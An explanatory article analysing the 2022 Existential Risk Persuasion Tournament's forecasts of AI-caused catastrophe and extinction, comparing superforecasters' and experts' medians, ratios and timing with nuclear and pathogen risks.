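# AI catastrophe and AI extinction forecasts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

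## The tournament and its two questions about AI

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting competition about the gravest dangers to humanity this century. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate and useful, ran it from June to October 2022. The 169 participants estimated the probability of disasters from artificial intelligence, nuclear war and other causes, and debated their estimates in writing.

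Two questions were about AI. One asked for the chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, which the organisers called a catastrophe. The other asked for the chance that AI causes extinction, which they defined to include any fall in the world population below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives the median forecasts for 2100. The median superforecaster, a generalist with a record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions, put catastrophe at 2.13% and extinction at 0.38%. The median AI expert put them at 12% and 3%. Both groups thought catastrophe was several times more likely than extinction, and the size of that gap may reflect how they pictured an AI disaster.

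Ezra Karger, an economist and research director at the Institute, described the project's origins to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He and Philip Tetlock, whose earlier research identified the superforecasters, applied for a grant in the summer of 2021. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, and people widely cited its table of estimates for each risk, although these were one person's judgement. Karger and Tetlock could find no systematic survey to compare them with. Existing statements about AI risk were also hard to compare, because some writers meant that people would find AI annoying and others meant human extinction. The team spent about six months on definitions before anyone made a forecast.

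### Who took part

The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar's post reverses these figures, which must be a mistake, because its own table has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological risk results, gives 89 and 80, and the Institute's breakdown of the experts adds up to 80: 32 in AI, 15 generalists who study long-run risks to humanity, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk, and 9 in climate. Of the 32 AI experts, 30 answered the catastrophe question and 29 the extinction question, so the expert medians come from a small group.

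The organizers recruited the superforecasters through Good Judgment Inc., a company that runs forecasting tournaments. Some had received the label in a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, and the rest had finished near the top of the company's later contests. They had earned their reputation on questions that resolve within about two years, such as who will win a foreign election or what gold will cost.

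The Institute recruited experts by writing to existential-risk organisations, university departments and research laboratories, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest. Two analysts sorted them by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The resulting group was a mixture of well-published AI researchers, graduate students and think-tank staff, and it leaned towards people who already took existential risk seriously. In the year before the tournament, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working on the subject, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that gives existential risk a high priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Williams warns against treating the biological experts as typical of their field, and the Institute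 recruited the AI experts through the same channels.

Tetlock's team offered participants $2,000 to $10,000 each, depending on engagement and accuracy, and asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks. Many people found this too much. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out. Yet the final table includes 30 of the 32 AI experts. Either the AI experts dropped out far less often than experts in other fields, or the table includes the last answers of people who had left.

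The Institute also asked members of the public some of the same questions. In a separate post, Williams describes this sample as college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States.

### Four stages of forecasting

The tournament had 59 questions, according to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which draws on the tournament for estimates of biological risk. All participants had to answer the questions about existential risks. Each participant also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, on topics such as AI progress and spending on the largest AI training runs, and could choose to answer more.

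Karger described the tournament's four stages to Rodriguez and Harris. Participants first made forecasts without seeing anyone else's. They then joined teams made up either of superforecasters or of experts from every field, and revised their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and participants revised their forecasts again. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts, and its members could update their own once more. The published medians come from this last stage. Forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

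At each stage participants had to explain their forecasts, and they wrote more than five million words. Each team also wrote a joint summary with the best case for its median, the arguments for higher and lower figures that it found plausible, and the main points still in dispute. Much of what is known about the reasoning behind the AI forecasts comes from these summaries. Williams cautions that team members contributed to them unevenly, so they are an incomplete record of what individuals thought.

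Some participants criticised the format in comments on the Institute's announcement. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and then usually waiting more than a week for a reply from teammates who were "mostly anonymous usernames". Another doubted that such complicated arguments could work in comment threads and had wanted to set up calls. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid them to persuade each other.

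### What the two AI questions asked

For the extinction question, forecasters estimated the probability that AI would wipe out humanity or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, with separate answers for 2030, 2050 and 2100. The catastrophe question covered the same dates, and the Institute set its threshold at the death of 10% of "humans alive at the beginning of a five-year period". Karger and Williams say at least 10% and Hadshar says more than 10%, but the difference has no practical effect. The forecasts are cumulative. A forecast for 2100 covers everything from 2022 onwards, so it cannot be lower than the same person's forecast for 2050.

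About 8 billion people were alive in 2022. On that figure the two thresholds look like this:

| | Deaths needed | People left alive |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 800 million | at most 7.2 billion |
| Extinction | just under 8 billion | fewer than 5,000 |

To count as extinction, a disaster has to leave fewer than one person in 1.6 million alive. A disaster that killed 99.9% of people would leave 8 million survivors, so it would count as a catastrophe but not as extinction.

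Anyone who answers consistently must give catastrophe at least as high a probability as extinction. The extinction question has no five-year clause, but in practice any decline to extinction by 2100 would be fast enough to include a catastrophe. A population that fell at a steady rate from 8 billion in 2022 to 5,000 in 2100 would shrink by about 60% every five years, and a slower decline at first would require a faster one later.

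It is harder to decide whether AI caused a catastrophe than to count the deaths. Karger said the definition of an AI-caused existential catastrophe ran to about three pages. The team summaries that Hadshar collected show that forecasters applied the idea broadly. Some considered the release of a lethal pathogen "either accidentally or intentionally by an AI". Others thought of armed forces that use AI in their strategic planning and accidentally start a nuclear war, or of quite narrow systems failing inside the energy, food or financial networks. One team imagined an AI that lowers the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, regardless of the effect on living things. On this reading, an AI can be the cause without intending harm or using a method of killing unique to machines.

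So one disaster could fall under several headings. Williams suggests that experts on biological risk may have been thinking of an AI that deliberately releases a pathogen, which the tournament's questions about state and non-state bioweapons may not have covered. Because of this overlap, the separate risks can't simply be added together, and the Institute asked about the total risk of catastrophe and of extinction separately.

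Despite the tournament's name, neither AI question covers disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future.

### Rewarding forecasts about 2100

Forecasting tournaments normally reward accuracy once the outcome is known. A common measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. For a question about 2100, the organisers would have to wait 78 years to calculate the score, and even then it would barely separate forecasts of rare events. If AI has not caused extinction by 2100, a forecaster who said 3% gets 0.0009 and one who said 0.38% gets about 0.00001, both almost perfect scores. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) concluded in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a paper from shortly before the tournament, that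 ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and good proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

For dates after 2030 the Institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for accurately predicting other forecasters' answers. Participants first gave their own probability for an event such as AI extinction by 2100, then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would answer. The closer these predictions came to the two groups' actual forecasts, the higher the participant's reciprocal score. If the targets were the final medians of 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts, someone who predicted 0.5% and 4% would do well, while someone who predicted 5% for both would do badly, regardless of their own beliefs about AI.

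Rewarding forecasters for predicting other people's answers can encourage them to be accurate. Suppose two panels of good forecasters cannot confer with each other, and each forecaster earns more by coming closer to the other panel's answer. They know that the other panel is capable, has the same evidence and faces the same incentive. With no other way to coordinate, the natural guess is the answer that careful work on the evidence would produce, so both panels have a reason to do that work. In a randomised experiment by its developers, this method produced forecasts about as accurate as those made under Brier scoring.

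The XPT departed from this clean case because its participants debated for months in mixed teams, and so had a good deal of direct information about the opinions they were predicting. A person could score well by knowing what the others thought. Reciprocal scoring also does not penalise an error that everybody shares. Participants who thought the majority badly wrong could still say so, because they gave their own forecast separately from their prediction of the others' forecasts. Hadshar reports that those with the highest reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of risk, which is one reason the merits of the method matter for the AI figures.

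The Forecasting Research Institute also paid bonuses to participants who both wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted other people's forecasts. It wanted to reward arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, since an argument can easily persuade people to make a worse forecast. Nobody can yet tell which arguments improved the forecasts for 2100 and which made them worse. The first real check on the dated risk forecasts comes in 2030. According to the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the next group of questions resolves then, and the Institute can examine whether the people who do well on them hold different views about long-run risk.

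### Why the results are medians

A group's median is the middle answer when its answers are ranked from lowest to highest. On the extinction question, that is the fifteenth answer for the 29 AI experts and the midpoint between the forty-fourth and forty-fifth answers for the 88 superforecasters.

The Institute chose medians over averages, which a single extreme answer can change greatly. A reader commenting on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* noted that superforecasters' answers on AI extinction by 2030 had a median of 0.0001% and a maximum of 10%. Among 88 people, that single answer of 10% adds 0.11 percentage points to the average, which is enough to make the average more than a thousand times the median. The person who replied called the distribution "decidedly un-Gaussian", meaning that it looks nothing like a bell curve.

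A geometric mean, which multiplies the answers together and takes a root, works better for numbers that differ by factors of a thousand, but a single answer of zero makes the whole mean zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the spread in the XPT's answers, reports that between five and eight superforecasters answered zero on each of four extinction questions, and it has to leave those answers out of its averages. A median can include them because it counts a zero like any other low answer.

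A median does not show how extreme the highest and lowest forecasts are. If the most worried quarter of the AI experts had doubled their estimates, the published median of 3% would not have changed. The median forecasts for catastrophe and extinction may also come from different people, so the ratio between them may not match any one forecaster's view.

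## How the ratio differed between the two groups

Dividing a group's catastrophe forecast by its extinction forecast gives the catastrophe-to-extinction ratio. For 2100 the ratio is about 5.6 for the superforecasters (2.13% divided by 0.38%) and 4 for the AI experts (12% divided by 3%). It is easier to interpret upside down. If every extinction is also a catastrophe, then

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction | catastrophe)

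where P stands for probability and the last term is the probability of extinction in those futures that contain a catastrophe. Dividing both sides by P(catastrophe) gives

P(extinction | catastrophe) = P(extinction) / P(catastrophe)

The ratio is only an implied conditional probability, because the tournament had no question about how likely an AI catastrophe was to result in extinction.

The superforecasters' median forecasts were a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance of AI extinction, in which AI brings the population below 5,000. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an 18% chance of extinction if a catastrophe occurs. The experts' medians were 12% and 3%, which give a conditional probability of 25%. The groups were therefore far apart on the probability of an AI catastrophe but fairly close on the probability that a catastrophe would be an extinction.

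The two groups' ratios were not close at earlier dates. The table gives the medians Hadshar reports for all three dates, and the ratios and conditional probabilities calculated from them.

| Group | By the end of | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio | Implied conditional probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 100 | 1% |
| | 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 24 | 4% |
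| | 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 5.6 | 18% |
| AI experts | 2030 | 0.35% | 0.02% | 17.5 | 6% |
| | 2050 | 5% | 1.1% | 4.5 | 22% |
| | 2100 | 12% | 3% | 4 | 25% |

Both groups' ratios are lower for later dates. Nearly all of the fall in the experts' ratio occurs by 2050, but the superforecasters' ratio is still 24 for 2050 and falls by three quarters between then and 2100.

The ratios for 2030 are the least reliable because very small differences in the forecasts change them a lot. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by that date was one in a million. If it had been two in a million, their ratio would have been 50 instead of 100.

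### Splitting the disagreement on extinction

The probability of extinction is the probability of catastrophe times the probability of extinction given a catastrophe, so the gap between the groups can be split into the same two factors. For 2100, the experts' catastrophe forecast was 5.6 times the superforecasters' and their conditional probability was 1.4 times as high. Allowing for rounding, the product of these is 7.9, the ratio between the two groups' extinction forecasts. The same split works for the other dates.

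| By the end of | Experts' extinction forecast, as a multiple of the superforecasters' | Part due to catastrophe | Part due to the conditional probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 200 | 35 | 5.7 |
| 2050 | 37 | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| 2100 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 1.4 |

The superforecasters and experts gave different forecasts for extinction by 2100 mainly because they disagreed about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. If the superforecasters had kept their own catastrophe forecast but accepted the experts' view that a quarter of catastrophes are extinctions, their extinction forecast would have risen only from 0.38% to 0.53%. If they had instead accepted the experts' 12% forecast for catastrophe and kept their own conditional probability of extinction, their extinction forecast would have risen to 2.1%, most of the way to the experts' 3%.

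For 2050, the differences in catastrophe forecasts and in the conditional probability of extinction given catastrophe contribute about equally to the gap between the two groups' extinction forecasts. Replacing the superforecasters' conditional probability with the experts' would raise the superforecasters' extinction forecast from 0.03% to 0.16%. Replacing only their catastrophe forecast would raise it to 0.21%, and replacing both would give the experts' forecast of 1.1%.

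### Before and after 2050

The forecasts are cumulative, so the figures above for later dates also include earlier disasters. Subtracting each median from the next gives a rough forecast for the period between the two dates.

| Period | Superforecasters: catastrophe | Extinction | Conditional | AI experts: catastrophe | Extinction | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 1% | 0.35% | 0.02% | 6% |
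| 2030–2050 | 0.72% | 0.03% | 4% | 4.65% | 1.08% | 23% |
| 2050–2100 | 1.40% | 0.35% | 25% | 7% | 1.9% | 27% |

Nearly all of the difference between the groups' conditional probabilities comes from the years before 2050, when the experts' figure is more than five times the superforecasters'. For the second half of the century, the two groups' figures are practically the same.

The superforecasters placed about a third of the century's AI catastrophe risk before 2050, but only 8% of its AI extinction risk. The shares from the experts' median forecasts were 42% and 37%. The experts therefore put the two risks on roughly the same timetable, while the superforecasters put extinction risk much later than catastrophe risk.

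Matt Clancy made a similar calculation for pandemics in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, converting the tournament's medians for the three dates into an average annual risk for each period. For example, the superforecasters' annual risk of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of people rose from 0.04% before 2030 to 0.06% between 2030 and 2050. Clancy called this weak evidence, because most changes between periods were much smaller than the spread of the underlying forecasts.

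The superforecasters' forecast of extinction risk from AI rises from 0.0015% a year in 2030–2050 to 0.007% a year afterwards, nearly a fivefold increase. The other three annual risks fall: the superforecasters' catastrophe risk from about 0.036% to 0.028%, the experts' catastrophe risk from 0.23% to 0.14%, and the experts' extinction risk from 0.054% to 0.038%.

One explanation is that many superforecasters thought extinction would take a much more capable AI than a catastrophe would. In the team summaries that Hadshar collected, one team's case for a low extinction forecast was that a disaster on that scale "would likely only occur if we have AGI". The Institute defined AGI (artificial general intelligence) in a later survey as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transform the world as profoundly. On the catastrophe question, forecasters also considered narrow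 systems used in war or in the food supply. Someone who expected AGI late in the century, if at all, could therefore expect an AI catastrophe in the 2040s and still think extinction in that decade almost impossible.

The teams argued about when AGI would arrive. Some members thought it would take at least one more scientific breakthrough beyond current methods, and pointed to confident predictions by people such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil that had not come true. Others were impressed by 2022 systems such as PaLM, Google's large language model, and AlphaCode, which writes code. One forecaster thought that most researchers ten years earlier would have considered such abilities very unlikely by 2022. The later teams included both superforecasters and experts, so readers cannot tell from the summaries which group held which view.

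Timing can account for the difference in the conditional probability, which is gone after 2050, but it cannot explain the whole disagreement. Based on the subtracted medians, the experts' catastrophe risk is 6.5 times the superforecasters' in 2030–2050 and 5 times in 2050–2100. If the superforecasters had merely expected the same dangers a few decades later, their catastrophe risk should have come much closer to the experts' by the end of the century.

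### The ratio of medians and the median ratio

The comparison so far treats each group as one person, but a group's median catastrophe forecast and median extinction forecast may come from different people. An example with five invented forecasters shows how large the resulting error can be. Both versions of the example use the same five catastrophe forecasts and the same five extinction forecasts, and differ only in who gives which extinction forecast.

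| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction, version A | Ratio A | Extinction, version B | Ratio B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.25 | 0.4% | 1.25 |
| Ben | 1% | 0.01% | 100 | 0.5% | 2 |
| Chen | 2% | 0.02% | 100 | 0.01% | 200 |
| Dora | 10% | 5% | 2 | 5% | 2 |
| Eli | 20% | 0.5% | 40 | 0.02% | 1,000 |
| **Median** | **2%** | **0.4%** | **40** | **0.4%** | **2** |

In both versions, the median forecasts are 2% for catastrophe and 0.4% for extinction, close to the superforecasters' real medians for 2100, and the ratio of medians is 5. But the median forecaster's own ratio is 40 in version A and 2 in version B, and nobody in either version has a ratio near 5. As a probability of extinction given catastrophe, the ratio of medians implies 20%, while the median forecaster's own ratio implies 2.5% in version A and 50% in version B.

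The median ratio can differ from the ratio of the medians even if everyone ranks in the same order on both questions. Chen would then give the median answer to both and have a ratio of 5, but the others' ratios would be 50, 50, 20 and 4, so the median ratio would be 20.

A geometric mean works better because the geometric mean of the catastrophe answers, divided by that of the extinction answers, always equals the geometric mean of the individual ratios. In the example, it is about 16 in both versions. The ratio of ordinary averages can also be interpreted in terms of individual beliefs, since it corresponds to an average of everyone's conditional probabilities that gives more weight to people who think a catastrophe is likely. The ratio of medians has no such interpretation.

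The ratio of the medians can still be a reasonable estimate of the risk itself. On the tournament questions that have resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median of participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation. If the medians for catastrophe and extinction are both good estimates of the true probabilities, dividing the extinction median by the catastrophe median gives a good estimate of the true probability of extinction given a catastrophe, even if no forecaster believes that figure. Only the individual answers can show how severe the forecasters thought an AI disaster would be.

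### The spread of individual forecasts

The gap between the ratio of medians and the median ratio can be large only if people disagree widely, and on AI extinction they did. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, analysed 163 individual forecasts of it for 2100, apparently those of the superforecasters together with experts from every field. The analysis expresses them as annual risks. A constant annual risk *a* over the 78 years from the start of 2023 to the end of 2100 gives a total risk of 1 − (1 − *a*)^78, and with that formula the figures become easier to read:

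| Position among the non-zero forecasts | Annual risk | Total risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.0000000000128% | one in 100 billion |
| 5th percentile | 0.00000121% | about one in a million |
| Median | 0.0129% | 1% |
| 95th percentile | 0.593% | 37% |
| Highest | 3.19% | 92% |

Seven more people, six of them superforecasters, answered exactly zero. Grilo calls such answers unreasonable because nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive, but supposes these people meant an astronomically low number.

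The annual risk at the 95th percentile is 489,000 times that at the 5th, while switching between the usual kinds of average changes the annual risk by a factor of about 22. Grilo points out that the estimate depends far more on whether one listens to the optimists or the pessimists than on how one averages their forecasts.

A person's extinction forecast also limits their ratio. A catastrophe forecast cannot exceed 100%, so the ratio cannot exceed one divided by the extinction forecast. Anyone who gave extinction 37% has a ratio of at most 2.7, and the person who gave it 92% has a ratio of at most 1.09. For someone who gave extinction one in a million, the ratio could be anything from 1 to a million. The six superforecasters who gave extinction zero have an infinite ratio if they gave catastrophe any probability above zero, and no ratio otherwise. The forecasters most worried about extinction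 must therefore have low ratios, whatever they thought about the chance of survivors.

Grilo's analysis covers the extinction questions but not the matching answers on catastrophe, and Hadshar's tables contain only medians, so neither gives each person's ratio. However, the anonymised forecasts are public in the Forecasting Research Institute's *xpt-lib*, a package of data and code for reproducing the tournament's results. It includes a user ID for each forecaster and lists showing which IDs belong to superforecasters and which to experts in each field. An analyst could take each person's last answers to the two AI questions, divide one by the other, and rank the results within each group. They could also check whether anyone inconsistently gave extinction a higher probability than catastrophe.

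An analyst would have to decide how to treat the zeros and the few people who answered only one of the questions. The tournament's website also sometimes recorded the wrong time for a forecast, and the Forecasting Research Institute says its correction excluded valid forecasts in a few cases. Those exclusions could affect the results for the 29 AI experts, but would hardly matter for the 88 superforecasters.

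Individual answers would also make the calculation by period more reliable, because subtracting medians can mislead just as dividing them can. Suppose three people put the risk of catastrophe by 2050 at 0%, 1% and 5%, and the risk by 2100 at 6%, 2% and 5.5%, respectively. The medians are 1% and 5.5%, which suggests 4.5 percentage points of risk after 2050. But the three people added 6, 1 and 0.5 points, so the median increase is 1 point. This problem probably has little effect on the superforecasters' extinction figure for the period between 2050 and 2100, because their median for 2050 is so small that subtracting it makes little difference. It is a greater risk for their catastrophe figure, because the 2050 median is a third of the 2100 median.

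### How easily the medians move

The medians also depend on who answered. The Institute surveyed participants after the tournament, and 78 superforecasters replied. Hadshar reports the tournament forecasts of those 78 separately. Their median for AI extinction by 2100 is 0.225%, compared with 0.38% for all 88 superforecasters. Leaving out ten people can move the median by at most five places in the ranking, but here it lowered the median by about two fifths. If the catastrophe median had stayed at 2.13%, the implied conditional probability would have dropped from 18% to 11%. However, the catastrophe median might also have been lower, since the people who did not reply could have had high catastrophe forecasts too.

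Among the AI experts who replied to the survey, 21 had given a tournament forecast, and their median for extinction was 2% instead of 3%. With the catastrophe figure unchanged at 12%, the ratio of extinction to catastrophe is 17% instead of 25%. The absence of a few people could easily create or remove a gap as large as the one between the two groups, whose ratios were 18% and 25%.

Hadshar also reports medians for the fifth of each group that best predicted other people's forecasts, which was only 16 superforecasters and 5 experts. For 2100, these superforecasters' medians were 1.82% for catastrophe and 0.088% for extinction, and the experts' were 3% and 0.24%. The implied probabilities of extinction given catastrophe are 5% and 8%, about a quarter and a third of the figures for the full groups.

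Even so, the pattern over time is similar. Subtracting the 2050 medians gives a conditional probability for 2050–2100 of about 6% in both groups. For 2030–2050, it is 0.4% for the superforecasters and 17% for the experts. These people are also members of the full groups, so their forecasts don't independently confirm the pattern, and the median of five experts is one person's answer. But the timing pattern seems more robust than the estimate of about a quarter for the late-century conditional probability. For 2030, however, the superforecasters' ratio is 10 and the experts' is 100, the reverse of the order in the full groups.

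### Extinctions that fall outside the count

The formula for the conditional probability holds only if every extinction is also a catastrophe. The wording of the two questions allows an exception, because if AI led people to stop having children, humanity could die out without AI killing anyone.

This exception makes almost no difference before 2100. Someone born in 2022 turns 78 that year, so many millions of people would still be alive even if all births had stopped when the tournament ended. For the population to fall below 5,000 by then, AI would also have to kill most of the people already living, which would be a catastrophe. Over two or three centuries, a collapse in births alone could reduce the population that far, and the formula would no longer be reliable.

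The cutoff date matters more. If a catastrophe in 2095 kills most people and the last survivors die in 2110, it counts as a catastrophe by 2100 but not as an extinction. The implied conditional probability therefore understates how many catastrophes would eventually end in extinction. The effect is strongest for the earliest date, because a catastrophe in 2028 would have less than three years to cause extinction before the cutoff.

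A delay between catastrophe and extinction could produce the superforecasters' whole pattern without any change in what AI can do. Suppose that 23% of catastrophes end in extinction 17 years later, and that the catastrophe risk in each period is spread evenly over its years. Extinctions by the end of 2050 then come from catastrophes by the end of 2033, which have a probability of about 0.12% based on the superforecasters' medians, and 23% of that is 0.03%. Extinctions by 2100 come from catastrophes by 2083, which have a probability of 1.65%, and 23% of that is 0.38%. Both results match the superforecasters' median extinction forecasts. For the experts, a share of 26% and a delay of 3 years reproduce their medians of 1.1% and 3%.

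Two adjustable numbers will usually fit two medians, so the match is not evidence that the forecasters reasoned this way. But it does show that the superforecasters could have given a low conditional probability for 2050 while believing that about a quarter of AI catastrophes end in extinction, the same proportion as in the experts' medians. The groups could have disagreed about how long the last survivors would hold out or about when AI would become capable of killing everyone, and the medians are not enough to tell which.

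The survey after the tournament comes closest to testing the role of timing. The Institute asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070 and give the probability of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters' medians were 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, and those of 23 AI experts were 6% and 7%. So two thirds of the superforecasters' risk by 2200 fell after 2100, the tournament's cutoff, compared with one seventh of the experts'.

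The gap between the groups also narrowed. In the tournament forecasts of the people who replied, the experts' median for AI extinction by 2100 was about 9 times the superforecasters'. When they assumed AGI by 2070, the ratio was 6 for extinction by 2100 and 2.3 for extinction by 2200. The Institute also asked participants to assume instead that world output in some year before 2070 would be more than 15% above its previous peak. The superforecasters again gave 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while the experts gave 3% and 5%, so the gap by 2200 was less than twofold. On these figures, much of the disagreement about extinction is about how soon it could happen.

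But the survey question, as Hadshar quotes it, is about human extinction and doesn't specify that AI has to cause it, even though Hadshar's table labels the answers as AI extinction risk. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes by 2100 was already 1%. The rise in their forecast from 0.225% to 1% may therefore be due as much to counting other causes as to assuming AGI. The further rise to 3% by 2200 is ambiguous in the same way, because it also includes another century of risk from nuclear weapons and engineered diseases.

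## The same ratio for nuclear war, pandemics and natural disasters

Participants also forecast catastrophe and extinction from nuclear weapons, pathogens and other natural disasters, using the same two thresholds. These forecasts help separate their beliefs about AI from how they thought about disasters in general.

The table gives the medians for 2100. The experts in each row specialize in that hazard, except in the last row, which covers experts from every field. Hadshar gives no expert median for non-disease natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions.

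| Cause | Superforecasters: catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio | Experts: catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 5.6 | 12% | 3% | 4 |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 54 | 8% | 0.55% | 15 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 80 | 3% | 1% | 3 |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 560 | 0.85% | 0.01% | 85 |
| Other natural disasters | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 12 | – | – | – |
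| All causes | 9.05% | 1% | 9 | 20% | 6% | 3.3 |

Among the superforecasters, AI has the lowest ratio of catastrophe risk to extinction risk of any single cause. Their medians imply that 18% of AI catastrophes would be extinctions, compared with 9% for asteroids and similar disasters, 1.9% for nuclear weapons, 1.3% for engineered pathogens and 0.2% for natural pathogens. These figures differ by a factor of up to about 100, so the superforecasters as a group did not apply one rule of thumb about how often a catastrophe kills everyone.

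AI is less unusual in the experts' forecasts. The biological risk experts' medians imply that a third of catastrophes from engineered pathogens would cause human extinction, while the AI experts' medians imply a quarter for AI catastrophes. But only seven biological risk experts answered, so each of their medians is one person's forecast.

### Where the two groups disagreed

The experts' extinction forecasts can again be split into a part due to catastrophe and a part due to the conditional probability of extinction.

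| Cause | Experts' extinction forecast, as a multiple of the superforecasters' | Part due to catastrophe | Part due to the conditional probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 7.9 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| Nuclear weapons | 7.4 | 2 | 3.7 |
| Engineered pathogens | 100 | 3.8 | 27 |
| Natural pathogens | 5.6 | 0.85 | 6.5 |
| All causes | 6 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

AI is the only hazard in the table for which the groups disagreed mainly about the chance of a catastrophe. For nuclear weapons and both kinds of pathogen, they disagreed more about whether a catastrophe would kill everyone.

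Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about long-run threats from AI. The gap on AI extinction is hardly wider, proportionally, than the gap on nuclear extinction. The proportional gaps differ more for catastrophe, where the AI experts' median forecast was 5.6 times the superforecasters' and the nuclear experts' median was twice as high.

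The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the disagreement on nuclear extinction may be more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. Nuclear winter is the cooling that would follow if soot from burning cities blocked sunlight, and it could ruin harvests around the world. Forecasts by experts from other fields fit this explanation. Their median for nuclear catastrophe was 8%, the same as the nuclear experts', but they put extinction at 0.19%, compared with the nuclear experts' 0.55%.

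### Why AI and nuclear war change places

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. These views are consistent because their medians imply that an AI catastrophe is about ten times as likely as a nuclear one to result in extinction.

Whether AI or nuclear weapons ranked higher also depends on the date. For 2030, the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were 50 times as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe and 10 times as likely to cause extinction. For 2050, they still thought nuclear weapons were 2.5 times as likely to cause a catastrophe, but AI was three times as likely to cause extinction. Hadshar describes the extinction risk from AI as roughly an order of magnitude higher than that from nuclear weapons for both 2050 and 2100, which overstates the threefold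 and fivefold differences between the medians.

The experts' median forecasts for 2100 are higher for AI than for nuclear weapons, at 12% versus 8% for catastrophe and 3% versus 0.55% for extinction. Both forecasts are also higher for AI for 2050. For 2030, the catastrophe forecast is higher for nuclear weapons, at 1% versus 0.35%, and the extinction forecasts are the same, at 0.02%. However, AI specialists made the AI forecasts and nuclear specialists made the nuclear ones, and people who are unusually worried about a danger may be more likely to specialise in it.

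The reversal could also be weaker among the 16 superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers. Their median forecast for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088%, slightly above the 0.074% that superforecasters as a whole gave for nuclear extinction. Hadshar does not report these 16 people's nuclear forecasts.

### What each hazard would have to do

Forecasters who thought a nuclear catastrophe fairly likely pointed to close calls such as the Cuban missile crisis, and to the war in Ukraine. Others started from a base rate of zero, since the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, many thought that killing that many people would take either a large number of weapons aimed at population centres or a severe nuclear winter. Some therefore ruled out a catastrophe caused by terrorists, who could not plausibly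 acquire hundreds of weapons.

Forecasters thought extinction would be much harder to cause. A war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and neither side would have a reason to attack the Arctic tundra or isolated Pacific islands. A nuclear winter could still starve people there, but forecasters disagreed about how severe it would be. Some believed that a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that even a global war would. Nuclear winter models depend on the number, type and location of the explosions and on the season. They also use data from volcanic eruptions to estimate the effects of soot from burning cities, which may be different. One team noted that much of the research came from people who had campaigned for arms control, but it could not tell whether the campaigning had influenced the models or the models had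 influenced the campaigning.

It is harder to find out how forecasters reasoned about pathogens. The Institute's funders worried that written debate about how a disease could kill everyone might produce dangerous ideas. Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the Institute therefore left these questions out of the main tournament and asked them in surveys before and after it, without requiring forecasters to explain their answers. The medians in the table come from the later survey, which 73 superforecasters and seven experts on biological risk completed.

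When the teams discussed pathogens that kill more than 1% of humanity, they most often started from a historical rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year for natural diseases, which would mean a 20–24% chance by 2100. Most then lowered their forecasts because of vaccines, antibiotics, disease surveillance and better hygiene. One team added that many of the worst epidemics had struck people with no immunity, as smallpox did in the Americas. Now that travel connects almost all populations, a disease would probably have to be new to humans to kill on that scale.

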